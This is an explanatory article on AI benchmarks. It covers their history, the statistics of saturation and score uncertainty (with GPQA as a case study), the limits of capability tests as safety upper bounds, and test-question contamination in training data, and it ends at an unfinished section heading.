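# Benchmark saturation and the neutrality of AI capability benchmarks

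## What an AI benchmark is and what its scores are used for

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. Aspen Digital, an American technology-policy organisation, describes benchmarks in a 2025 primer as a type of standardised test, typically a list of prompts and a list of expected answers. Some benchmarks take their questions from examinations for people. The MATH dataset, for example, contains problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Others use tasks from a single profession. In the MAMA-MIA challenge, models mark breast cancers on MRI images and predict how patients will respond to treatment.

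Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to show that a new method works. Investors, customers and governments treat the scores as evidence of what AI can do. But a test can no longer distinguish the best models once they all score near the top, a problem researchers call saturation. Critics also ask whether a test can be neutral when the people who design or fund it hold views on AI policy.

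### From an ability to a number

Suppose a university group wants to know how well language models, AI systems that produce text and code in response to written prompts, can program. The group first has to define programming, and it settles on writing short Python functions for problems with a clear right answer. That definition leaves out much of a professional programmer's work, such as finding out what a customer wants.

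Next the group collects 200 questions. One calls for a function that takes a list of meetings, each with a start and end hour, and merges those that overlap. These questions are the test set, which the group uses to score the models and which no model should have seen in training.

The group then needs a scoring rule. For the meetings question, it writes a small program that runs the model's function on eight lists and compares the results with the expected ones. If one meeting runs from 9 to 11 and another from 10 to 12, the right answer is a single meeting from 9 to 12. Meetings from 9 to 10 and from 10 to 11 touch without clearly overlapping, so the person who wrote the question has to decide how to treat them, and chooses to merge them. A model whose function keeps them separate fails that check and gets zero for the whole question, because the group counts a question as solved only when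 all eight checks succeed.

The result also depends on the test setup, meaning the prompts, tools, software and computing budget given to the model. If the code a model first writes crashes on an empty list, the model scores zero under a setup that allows one attempt and no tools. Under a setup that lets it run its code before answering, it may find the crash, fix it and score one. Both setups are reasonable, but it isn't fair to compare a score from one with a score from the other.

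Finally the group runs the models and averages the results. Model A solves 164 of the 200 questions, or 82%, and Model B solves 158, or 79%. The group publishes both figures on a leaderboard, a public table that ranks models by score. The philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the calculation as an average error:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, n the number of questions, xᵢ a question, yᵢ its expected answer and ℓ the penalty, which in this case is 0 for a solved question and 1 for a failed one. Model A's average error is 36/200, or 0.18. This estimates its average error on all the questions of this kind that the group might have asked. The estimate is good if the model is independent of the test questions and the questions are a large enough random sample of their kind. With 200 questions, a score of 82% has a standard error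 of about 2.7 percentage points, so Model A's lead of three points may be luck.

Even a perfect estimate covers only short Python functions. One needs results from other coding tests to conclude that Model A is better on those tests, and also an argument that the questions capture what matters in programming to conclude that it is a better programmer. This is the problem of construct validity, which is how well a score reflects the ability the test's makers set out to measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score. On that view, the same 82% can be good evidence that a model writes short functions better than last year's model, but poor evidence that it can replace a junior programmer.

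### From speech recognition to ImageNet

Bill Highleyman set out many of the principles of benchmarking in a 1959 doctoral thesis on handwritten characters, and mailed the data to other researchers. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) says benchmarking became a norm only when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, insisted on it. For decades DARPA had given large grants to a few elite laboratories with few conditions, and its managers judged the work partly by how nervous the speakers looked at meetings. In 1985, when AI was out of favour and there was little money to spend, the DARPA manager Allen Sears proposed that researchers instead compete for the highest accuracy on data they had not seen.

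Another manager, Charles Wayne, organised the first contest, on speech recognition, in 1987. A team at Carnegie Mellon University used a system of hand-written rules, while the company BBN used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recordings which sounds and words are likely to follow one another. According to Koch and Peterson, the statistical system won narrowly, then won decisively against more teams the following year.

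Surviving documents make the first result look less clear-cut. David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards, which prepared the test material, set out the rules in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*. Each laboratory had to process 100 recorded sentences, and a sentence counted as correct only if every word was right. Laboratories could not tune their systems to the test sentences, though there were broad exceptions. But the two laboratories used different recordings. According to Pallett's *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, which covers the 1988 round, BBN reported on four speakers, using a system that had trained on each speaker's voice. Carnegie Mellon reported a month later on ten other speakers. The recorded tests for the two kinds of system shared 100 sentences from October 1987, and in June 1988 the bureau gave both the same 300. The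 1988 comparison is therefore stronger evidence than the narrow win of 1987.

Scoring caused the same sort of trouble as the touching meetings. BBN's system output "San Diego" as two words, while the answer key listed it as one. In response, the bureau wrote standard scoring software for every laboratory.

Accounts differ on how the contest relates to the "AI winter", a long period of scarce funding. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) links the start of the winter to the rule-based system's poor showing in 1987. Koch and Peterson say the winter came first. According to them, businesses had bought "expert systems", programs built from hand-written if-then rules, and funders withdrew when these products failed. DARPA then turned to benchmarks because it wanted a return on its money. The date of Sears's proposal favours their account.

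Benchmarks then spread from speech to other fields. David Aha, a graduate student, created the UCI repository, which made several datasets widely available. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that researchers could fit their algorithms on one part of a dataset and rank the algorithms by their performance on the other. In 1993, researchers at Bell Labs introduced MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that current methods classify with about 99.87% accuracy.

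The best-known case is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used in a yearly competition from 2010 to 2017. Models made five guesses at which of 1,000 classes each photograph belonged to, and the answer counted as correct if one guess matched the label. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points, and the field turned to deep learning, the training of large, many-layered neural networks. The lowest error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015.

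### Absolute scores and rankings

It was not obvious that this progress would matter outside ImageNet. Statisticians had advised researchers to lock test sets away, but machine-learning researchers put them on the internet and competed on them for years. Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026) examines why this worked anyway. His answer depends on the difference between an absolute score, such as 82%, and a ranking, such as A ahead of B. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that absolute scores do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, while rankings largely do. He therefore calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

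For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs using ImageNet's original method and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, but the order of the models hardly changed. In a version of the new test where scores fell by at most one percentage point, none of the thirteen leading models moved more than one place, even though less than half a point separated each from the next.

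Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tried a much harsher change. They built a dataset that matches ImageNet's dimensions, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 pictures each, but differs in almost everything else. They picked arbitrary classes that ImageNet does not contain. They used a text model that had never trained on ImageNet to choose pictures from a vast web crawl by caption alone. No human checked the labels, so many are wrong. They then trained six model designs that had marked the progress on ImageNet, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt, from scratch on the new data.

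The six models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The best reached only about 50%, compared with about 85% on ImageNet, but each model's relative improvement over AlexNet was roughly the same on both datasets. Salaudeen and Hardt knew which order to expect and could have tuned the models until it appeared. To prevent this, they decided beforehand to adjust only a few training settings, draw the values from the same range for every model, and give each model the same number of runs.

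Their explanation of why rankings stay the same when scores are wrong also fits the invented coding test. Suppose 20 of the 200 questions have faulty checks that no program can satisfy. If the faults are spread evenly, Model A drops from 82% to about 74% and Model B from 79% to about 71%. Both scores now understate the models' ability, but A is still ahead.

The result rests on only six designs, all of them landmarks, so it is better evidence about large improvements than about small differences between models. The models were also all trained on the same data, which is not true of language models. Hardt points out that language models train on huge web crawls whose contents the tester cannot control, so a worse model may rank higher because it "crammed better for the test". Many language-model leaderboards also combine results from dozens of tasks, and adding a weak model to them can reorder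 the leaders. For example, if a leaderboard averages each model's rank on each task, a new model that scores between two leaders on one task pushes the lower one down a place on that task, which can change their overall order. Benchmark makers therefore have to show that rankings of language models are stable, rather than assume it from the ImageNet result.

### Who makes the tests and who uses the scores

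The benchmarks used to test language models change quickly. For some years the standard one was MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collects every benchmark that 11 leading developers highlighted when they announced new models in 2025. The few in wide use included GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition for school pupils). Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that the leading benchmarks had largely saturated by mid-2026.

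Universities once dominated benchmark writing, but companies have now overtaken them. Of the people who wrote the 231 benchmarks in Baack and colleagues' collection, 43.9% had industry affiliations, 39.0% academic, 10.1% nonprofit and 0.4% government. The industry share was 49.3% for benchmarks from 2025 and 64.5% for those that Western developers highlighted. These figures cover only benchmarks that developers chose to advertise, so they are a poor guide to the tests that governments and commercial testing firms run for themselves. NGOs and "nascent political movements" now produce AI evaluations too, according to *The Standards Metaphor*, a law-journal article.

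Models are hard to compare from their announcements because a customer cannot rank two companies' models on a benchmark that only one of them reports. In the same data, 63.2% of the benchmarks were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release.

People use benchmark scores for different purposes. Developers use them to check whether a change has improved or harmed a model. Investors treat them as signs of a company's position, and Hardt notes that technology executives recite MMLU results to shareholders. Buyers want to know whether a model will do a particular job. Regulators may need to know whether a model can do something dangerous at all. A ranking is little use for that, since even the top model may be harmless, or even the bottom one dangerous.

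Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, asked 19 people in the United States how they used benchmarks in their decisions. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. All of them used scores to compare models, and low scores blocked a model more often than high scores secured its release. One participant described a team that went back to find its mistake before a launch because scores had dropped. Another called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. This asymmetry makes sense because a sudden fall usually has a cause worth finding, whatever the test measures, but a high score doesn't show whether the test resembles the job.

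Researchers were the exception, because a better score was often enough for them. One said that a paper that fails to beat the benchmark does not get published. People in product and policy roles wanted more than a score, and many built internal tests or relied on human trials. The sample is small, and Hardy and colleagues recruited it partly through their own contacts. Its members did not all agree, and one software developer had never seen anyone launch a model, or decide against launching one, because of a benchmark. But several found absolute scores hard to interpret. An engineer compared a benchmark to body weight, which is useful for following one person from week to week but misleading as a comparison between two people. Another asked whether a law firm should start relying on models when they all score between 70% and 80% on a test of legal work, or wait for 95%.

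## How a benchmark stops telling the best models apart

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its maximum and luck could explain their order. Whether luck could explain it depends on how far apart the models' scores are and how precisely the benchmark measures them.

### The error in a score and in a gap

In the invented coding test, Model A solved 82% of 200 questions and Model B solved 79%. Treat the 200 questions as a random sample from a much larger pool, of which A would solve a share s. Each question is then like the toss of a weighted coin that gives 1 with probability s and 0 with probability 1 − s. The variance of one toss, meaning the average squared distance from s, is

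s(1 − s)² + (1 − s)s² = s(1 − s)

Averaging over n independent questions divides this variance by n. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is the square root of the result:

SE(s) = √(s(1 − s)/n)

The true s is unknown, so testers use the measured score instead. For Model A, this gives a standard error of √(0.82 × 0.18/200), or 2.7 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured score, from about 77% to 87%.

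When two models take separate samples of questions, the variances of their scores add up:

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

The standard error of the gap between A and B is 4.0 points. A's three-point lead is three quarters of a standard error, and the 95% interval for the true gap runs from B leading by 5 points to A leading by 11. The group would need about 1,340 questions for a three-point lead to reach the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors.

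A small lead on a long test can therefore be better evidence than a larger lead on a short one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with two fictional models. One leads by 2.5 points on 5,000 mathematics problems, and the other leads by 3.1 points on 164 coding problems. Chance could well explain the 3.1-point lead but could not easily explain the 2.5-point lead.

The product s(1 − s) is largest at 50% and shrinks towards zero as scores approach 100%, so the standard error falls as models improve. But the gap between models usually falls faster. Suppose each new model makes half as many mistakes as the one before. On 200 questions, a rise from 60% to 80% is more than four standard errors. A rise from 96% to 98% also halves the mistakes but is only 1.2 standard errors. In general, if two models have small error rates of e and 2e, the gap is e and its standard error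 is about √(3e/n), so the gap is about √(ne/3) standard errors. Each time the best models halve their mistakes, the test needs twice as many questions to detect the next halving.

These formulas assume that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong at once. When Miller allowed for this using results from Anthropic's models, the standard error tripled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's (2026) finding that the standard errors in typical test software are 40% to 60% too small. In a review of 445 benchmark papers by Bean and colleagues, cited in *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

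### Why the ceiling is below 100%

Benchmark makers also make mistakes in their answer keys. With 20 faulty checks among the 200 coding questions, no model can score above 90%. On a multiple-choice question with a wrong key, a model loses the mark for giving the right answer. If a share w of the keys are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores 1 − w.

A reader who doesn't know about the errors in the answer key will think that models scoring 90% can still gain ten points. The errors can also distort the ranking of the top models. Near the ceiling, a model can overtake a better one by reproducing the question writers' mistakes, either because those mistakes are predictable or because the answer key was in the model's training data.

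Estimating w is hard for difficult tests because few people are qualified to check the answers. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, was intended to be one of the hardest tests of its kind. When its makers had a sample of the biology, chemistry and health questions reviewed again, experts disagreed with the official answer about 18% of the time. Some of those experts may have been wrong, so the share of faulty questions may differ from 18%.

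### Measuring saturation across 60 benchmarks

Ott and colleagues reported in 2022 that saturation was common, but gave no numerical definition. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, supplied one and applied it to 60 benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable but their scores are far from that level, the benchmark has stagnated. Stagnation can end when someone finds a better method. In slides for the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which models scored poorly for years before newer designs did better.

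This definition does not use human performance, because models can all outscore people and still differ measurably from one another. Reliable human scores are also often unavailable.

To choose the benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues went through 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added others, such as tests in several languages, to fill gaps. A team of 23 researchers recorded the properties of all 60 benchmarks.

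For each benchmark they took the scores of the top five models, s₁ to s₅, and divided the gap between first and fifth by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE(s₁ − s₅)

They then converted R into an index between 0 and 1:

S = exp(−R²)

If the first and fifth models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the error, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

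Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error in R by replacing the number of questions, n, with an "effective" number, the square root of n. They do this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the usual formula, the largest benchmarks would have tiny errors and look unsaturated almost regardless of their scores.

This choice changes the results a great deal. Take a benchmark of 500 questions on which the first model scores 94% and the fifth 91%. The square root of 500 is about 22, so the formula gives the error of a 22-question test:

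SE = √((0.94 × 0.06 + 0.91 × 0.09)/22.4) = 7.9 points

R is then 3/7.9, or 0.38, and the index is about 0.86, which counts as high saturation. With all 500 questions, the standard error is 1.7 points, R is 1.8 and the index is about 0.04, which counts as low saturation.

Clustered questions and other hidden sources of error are good reasons to use an effective size below n, but they don't justify cutting it to the square root of n. On DROP, a tripled standard error is equivalent to having about 1,000 independent questions instead of 9,622, while the square-root rule leaves 98.

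Akhtar and colleagues tested how much the choice matters. When they used the true number of questions, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same one of their five categories. They point out that most moves were to a neighbouring category and that the benchmarks' order from least to most saturated hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.92). This supports the claim that one benchmark is more saturated than another, but not the count of 29, which depends on where each benchmark falls relative to a fixed line.

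Their five worked cases show the size of the effect. The last two columns of this table give their figures, recalculated with the true number of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Published index | Gap in ordinary standard errors | Index with true size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
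| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 2.9 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 4.2 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 8.7 | below 0.01 |

The index is imperfect even when calculated with the true size. Five equally able models would still get different scores by luck, with a typical gap of about 1.6 standard errors between the highest and lowest. That gives an index of about 0.07, so a benchmark that couldn't separate the models at all would count as having low saturation. Tukey's range test, the standard correction for comparing the extremes of five models, raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 2.7 standard errors. By that rule, MATH-500 and LiveBench could no longer separate their top five models when Akhtar and colleagues collected the scores, while the other three benchmarks could. LiveCodeBench, which Akhtar and colleagues count among the 29,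 only just exceeds the threshold.

The index also leaves out half of the definition, because it depends on the gap between the models but hardly at all on how close they are to the ceiling. To address this, Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as an estimate of the ceiling, which puts the leading model at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench has the highest index of the five cases, yet its best models scored only about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues describe this case as stagnation. The 29 benchmarks therefore include both saturated and stagnated ones.

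#### What goes with saturation

Akhtar and colleagues conclude that older benchmarks are more saturated. Saturation was high or very high in 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old and 54.5% of those over five years old. The average saturation index rose from 0.51 in the youngest group to 0.52 in the middle one and 0.60 in the oldest. This trend is not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that age matters. Age may well matter, though, because it and test size had the most consistent effects in a statistical model that included all the benchmark properties together.

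Age probably has some effect, since developers have had longer to work on older tests, but the study can't separate that explanation from others. For example, the 40 benchmarks with documented faults, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, were more saturated than the other 20, but they were also about 20 months older on average. Researchers may have found more faults in them because they had more time to look.

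The effect of test size comes partly from the formula. A larger n makes the standard error smaller, which raises R and lowers the index even if the scores don't change. The advice to write more questions is still right, for the reasons in the derivation above.

Several other properties made less difference than Akhtar and colleagues had expected. Tests with free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests, and a test's popularity had no significant effect once they allowed for its age. Multilingual tests looked less saturated, but they were also younger, averaging 33 months compared with 49 for English-only tests. Keeping the questions private also made no measurable difference, though only four of the benchmarks did so. Tests written by experts, however, held up better than others of a similar age.

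### Comparing models question by question

The standard errors so far are calculated as if the two scores came from separate sets of questions. Models on a leaderboard normally answer the same questions and tend to do worse on the same ones. Testers can use this to compare the models more precisely.

Suppose A and B both solve 150 of the 200 coding questions and both fail 28. A alone solves 14 and B alone solves 8, which gives the same totals of 164 and 158. Subtracting B's result from A's on each question gives +1 on 14 questions, −1 on 8 and 0 on the other 178. The average difference is 0.03, the same three-point lead as before, and the variance is 22/200 − 0.03², or about 0.109. The standard error is √(0.109/200), or 2.3 points instead of 4.0.

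The error falls because a hard question lowers both scores and so cancels out in the subtraction. In symbols,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive if the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Miller calls this a "free" gain, because it requires no new questions. In the example it doesn't settle the matter, since A's lead is still only 1.3 standard errors.

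A language model can answer the same question differently each time, which adds a source of luck that older systems mostly lacked. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Testers can reduce prediction noise by running each question several times and averaging the results. Across many tests and more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise when models are compared question by question.

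HumanEval has 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of them, a tester who compares only their total scores needs a gap of 11 points to tell them apart. Comparing the scores question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. In an experiment on the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified, the same two steps turned a difference that looked like chance into one of 3.5 standard errors.

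Miller advises against trying to remove luck from a model's score by switching off the randomness in its answers. Without randomness, a model that used to get a true-or-false question right 60% of the time will get it right every time, and it will always fail a question it used to get right 40% of the time. The score then depends on luck in which questions were chosen, and repeating the same questions cannot average that out.

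Leaderboards also compare many models at once, which makes it more likely that some apparent differences aren't real. Five models make ten pairs, and if each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a false difference, the chance of at least one could be as high as 40%. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. He concludes that claims about which model beats which hold up only if the analysis compares the models question by question and corrects for the number of comparisons.

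These methods can make a test useful for longer, but readers can rarely apply them. A leaderboard that lists only total scores doesn't show which questions each model got right. The methods also can't correct a wrong answer key. Once two models disagree on only a handful of questions, there is little left to analyse.

### GPQA from hard test to archive

GPQA illustrates this whole process. David Rein and colleagues created the benchmark in late 2023, using graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They wanted the questions to be "Google-proof", meaning that a clever person from another field could not answer them even with web access. Experts wrote the questions, and other experts in the same field and skilled people from outside it tried to answer them. The work cost about $120,000.

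Most developers report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions on which the experts agreed and most of the outsiders failed. The experts scored 81.3% on this subset, according to LabIndex, a website that compiles benchmark data. Leaderboards often put the human expert score at 65%, which was the experts' score on the full collection, and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* attaches that figure to the Diamond questions. A model that scored 75% on Diamond had therefore not overtaken the experts there. The 81.3% figure is also hard to interpret, because the experts' own answers helped decide which questions went into the subset.

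Guessing gives 25%, and GPT-4 scored 38.8% in the original paper. Later results are easiest to compare on a leaderboard that runs the models itself, such as Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026). The May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 50%. OpenAI's o1, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers, scored 73%, and its successor o3 scored 84%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 92% in November 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 95.45% in February 2026.

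Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research group Epoch AI, thinks GPQA lasted a long time for a benchmark. In Epoch AI's podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, he says reasoning models quickly saturated some supposedly hard mathematics tests, while GPQA lasted about two years, until the winter of 2025. He attributes this to the effort that went into checking its questions. By May 2026, Epoch AI considered GPQA "clearly saturated" (*RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?*, 2026).

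Vals AI has archived GPQA Diamond and no longer runs it on new models. In its table of September 1, 2026, the first model scored 95.45% and the fifth 93.94%, a gap of three questions, with a standard error of 2.3 points. The index of Akhtar and colleagues would be 0.97 with their effective test size and 0.64 with the true test size. Under either version, these scores are close enough that luck could explain their order.

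On total GPQA scores alone, the first 24 models in the table are statistically indistinguishable from the leader. They include Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Luna, whose listed prices for input text differ by a factor of 50. A buyer can't use GPQA to decide whether the more expensive one is worth it.

Artificial Analysis still runs the test, and lists GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%. At a setting that lets it reason even more, the same model scored 96.1%, a difference of less than half a question.

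These scores may already be above the real ceiling. LabIndex reports Epoch AI's estimate that about 8% of the questions could be invalid. If so, a model that knew all the science and guessed on the invalid questions would score about 94%. If the best models score higher than that, the estimate may be too high, or the models may have been lucky, become good at predicting the question writers' mistakes, or seen some of the answers in training.

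### When saturation means success

Saturation can simply mean that models have learned the task. Saturation on MNIST, for example, shows that computers can read handwritten digits, and no harder version is needed to confirm it. Akhtar and colleagues say the same of any valid test of a clearly defined ability.

GPQA is a partial success of this kind. Burnham argues that models with high scores really can answer questions similar to those in the test. They have mastered difficult multiple-choice science questions, which was far from true in 2023. Their scores don't show that they can do everything a scientist with a doctorate can do, but that limit comes from what the test measures and would remain if the scores were still spread out. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation most harmful on tests with known faults, because people may wrongly believe that a question about AI's abilities has been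 settled.

A test can also saturate for the best models and remain useful for others. In the Vals AI table, GPT 5.4 scores 92% on GPQA Diamond and the smaller, cheaper GPT 5.4 Nano scores 78%, a gap of about four standard errors. That difference can still help someone choosing a low-cost model. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore describe saturation as a property of a test together with a particular group of models.

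Developers of the best models have little reason to keep reporting scores on a test that everyone does well on. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* found no MMLU or MATH-500 scores for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, although Indian models report their strongest results on those two tests, so readers can't see how far behind the Indian models are. Saturation may not explain the missing scores, since a developer may also leave out a test because of its cost or an unflattering result.

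### When no test can rule out an ability

Companies and governments also use tests to establish an upper limit on what a model can do. They reason that if a dangerous project requires a certain kind of task, and a model fails at such tasks even when skilled testers try hard to help it succeed, then the model can't carry out the project alone. Several AI companies have used this kind of argument to justify releasing their models.

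The argument works only while models fail the tests. A model that passes has one of the abilities the project requires but may lack others, so the result neither proves that the model is dangerous nor gives evidence that it is safe. Once the best models pass every available test, testers know the minimum level of the models' abilities but not their upper limit. Telling two models apart doesn't solve this, because the problem would exist even if there were only one model.

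This had begun to happen by early 2026. Anthropic had used tests to show that its earlier models fell short of a threshold in its safety policy, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests. The company instead asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, and they said no. Their opinion is relevant evidence, but outsiders have less reason to trust it than a test they could repeat.

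METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had a similar problem. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was 12 hours, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 60 hours. The model had succeeded on more than 80% of METR's tasks, leaving too few failures to estimate its time horizon precisely. METR has since introduced harder tasks.

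Harder tasks are expensive, however. Timing people on 50 new 32-hour tasks, with two people attempting each, takes 3,200 hours of specialist work. That could easily cost more than a million dollars, compared with about $120,000 for all of GPQA. The work also takes months, and models improve in the meantime. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI saw this happen with MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model has to rebuild a program without seeing its code. Models had mastered many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out.

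Epoch AI is more optimistic. In its view, only the old kind of benchmark has failed, which used text-only tasks with easily graded answers that human experts could complete within hours. Testers can drop any one of these conditions, for instance by using images, longer projects or problems that no human has solved. Adamczewski expects people to pay the higher costs because knowing what powerful systems can do matters more. Burnham adds that even a test already saturated at release is useful because it turns a vague impression of progress into a definite result.

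These are good reasons to expect that testers will keep finding tasks that separate the best models, but weaker reasons to expect that those tasks will set new upper limits on dangerous abilities. A model's failure on a test rules out a danger only if the danger requires the ability that the test measures. That becomes less likely as tests move beyond what human experts can do. People have carried out serious cyberattacks without being able to solve open problems in mathematics, so a model that fails such problems could still be capable of an attack.

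## Test questions in the training data

A model may answer a test question correctly because its training data contained the question, its answer or a close variant of either. Researchers call this contamination. Developers train language models on much of the public web, where most benchmarks are available. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which advises benchmark makers, warns that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith.

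### How the answers get in

In the simplest case, the training data contains a copy of the test. Web pages quote benchmark questions, and some public datasets include whole test sets. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched for benchmark questions in DCLM-baseline, a large collection of web text that runs to 2022. It found heavy overlap for 27.7% of the questions in MMLU and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a school science test. GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems, was almost absent from that collection, but 5.5% of its questions appeared in a web crawl from January 2025. These figures don't show what any particular model learned from the text.

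Paraphrased or translated test questions can also give a model the answers. The developers of Soofi S, a German and English language model, wanted to train it on reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks. Many benchmarks have a separate practice set labelled "train", but GPQA was published as a single set, which its hosting website labelled "train" by default. The developers' software chose datasets by label, so reworded GPQA questions entered the training data in English and machine-translated German. Members of the public noticed this soon after the release. The developers disclosed it in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) and withdrew their GPQA scores.

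Answers can also leak without the questions. Even after a developer deletes every exact copy of a test, fragments of solutions, online discussions and machine-written training text may remain, according to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026). In the invented coding test, a forum post explaining why touching meetings should merge would give away the hardest part of the question.

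Software repair benchmarks often use real bugs from public projects. The maintainers have already fixed these bugs, so the current code contains the answers. A model trained on that code may learn the fixes even if the benchmark itself is not in its training data.

### How much a leak raises a score

Suppose a model has memorised a fraction c of the questions and always gets those right. It solves a share p of the others, which is its true ability. Its score S is then

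S = c + (1 − c)p

If a model has memorised a share c of the questions, the leak adds c(1 − p) to its score, because it would have solved a share p of those questions anyway. If Model B, whose true ability is 79%, has memorised 40 of the 200 coding questions, its score rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.79, or 83.2%, which puts it ahead of Model A's 82%. The same leak would add 12 points for a model that can solve 40% of the questions, but only one point for a model that can solve 95%.

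Contamination helps weak models most, because they would otherwise get more of the memorised questions wrong. If two models have memorised the same share c of a test, the gap between their scores is multiplied by 1 − c, which makes them harder to tell apart.

The formula assumes that the memorised questions are as hard as the rest. The leak adds nothing to the score if the model could have solved all of them anyway, and adds the full c if it would have failed them all.

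The share of questions a model has memorised, c, may also be much smaller than the share in its training data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment that trained a small model on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of six entire benchmarks. Its average score was 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for a version trained on 15,000 clean examples. Under the formula, that gain is what we would expect if the model had memorised about 19% of the questions, even though its training data contained each one three times. On AIME 2025, the school mathematics competition, it still failed 60% of the time. Training on 1.2 million clean examples raised the average further, to 61.2%.

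### Searching the training data

Developers can search their training data for test questions before training. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open-source models, the developers searched every training document for runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that also appear in a benchmark question. Their tool's default was five. They scored each match, giving less weight to documents that contained only the question than to those that also contained the answer, and deleted documents that scored above a threshold. Requiring a longer run deletes less text that shares only a common phrase with a test, but it also misses more altered copies.

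As the K2-Horizon developers acknowledge, this kind of search can't find paraphrases or translations. "Write a function that merges overlapping meetings" and "Combine any appointments that clash" are requests for the same program but share no two consecutive words. Outsiders usually can't run the search because they don't have the training data. The public caught the mistake in Soofi S only because its developers had published the training data.

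The Soofi S developers had also tracked the model's benchmark scores during training, but no test showed a sudden jump that might have made them suspicious. The model's GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, while its score on HumanEval, which had no known leak of this kind, rose by 18.3 points. Nobody can tell from the curve how much of the GPQA rise came from the leaked questions.

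### Asking the model what it remembers

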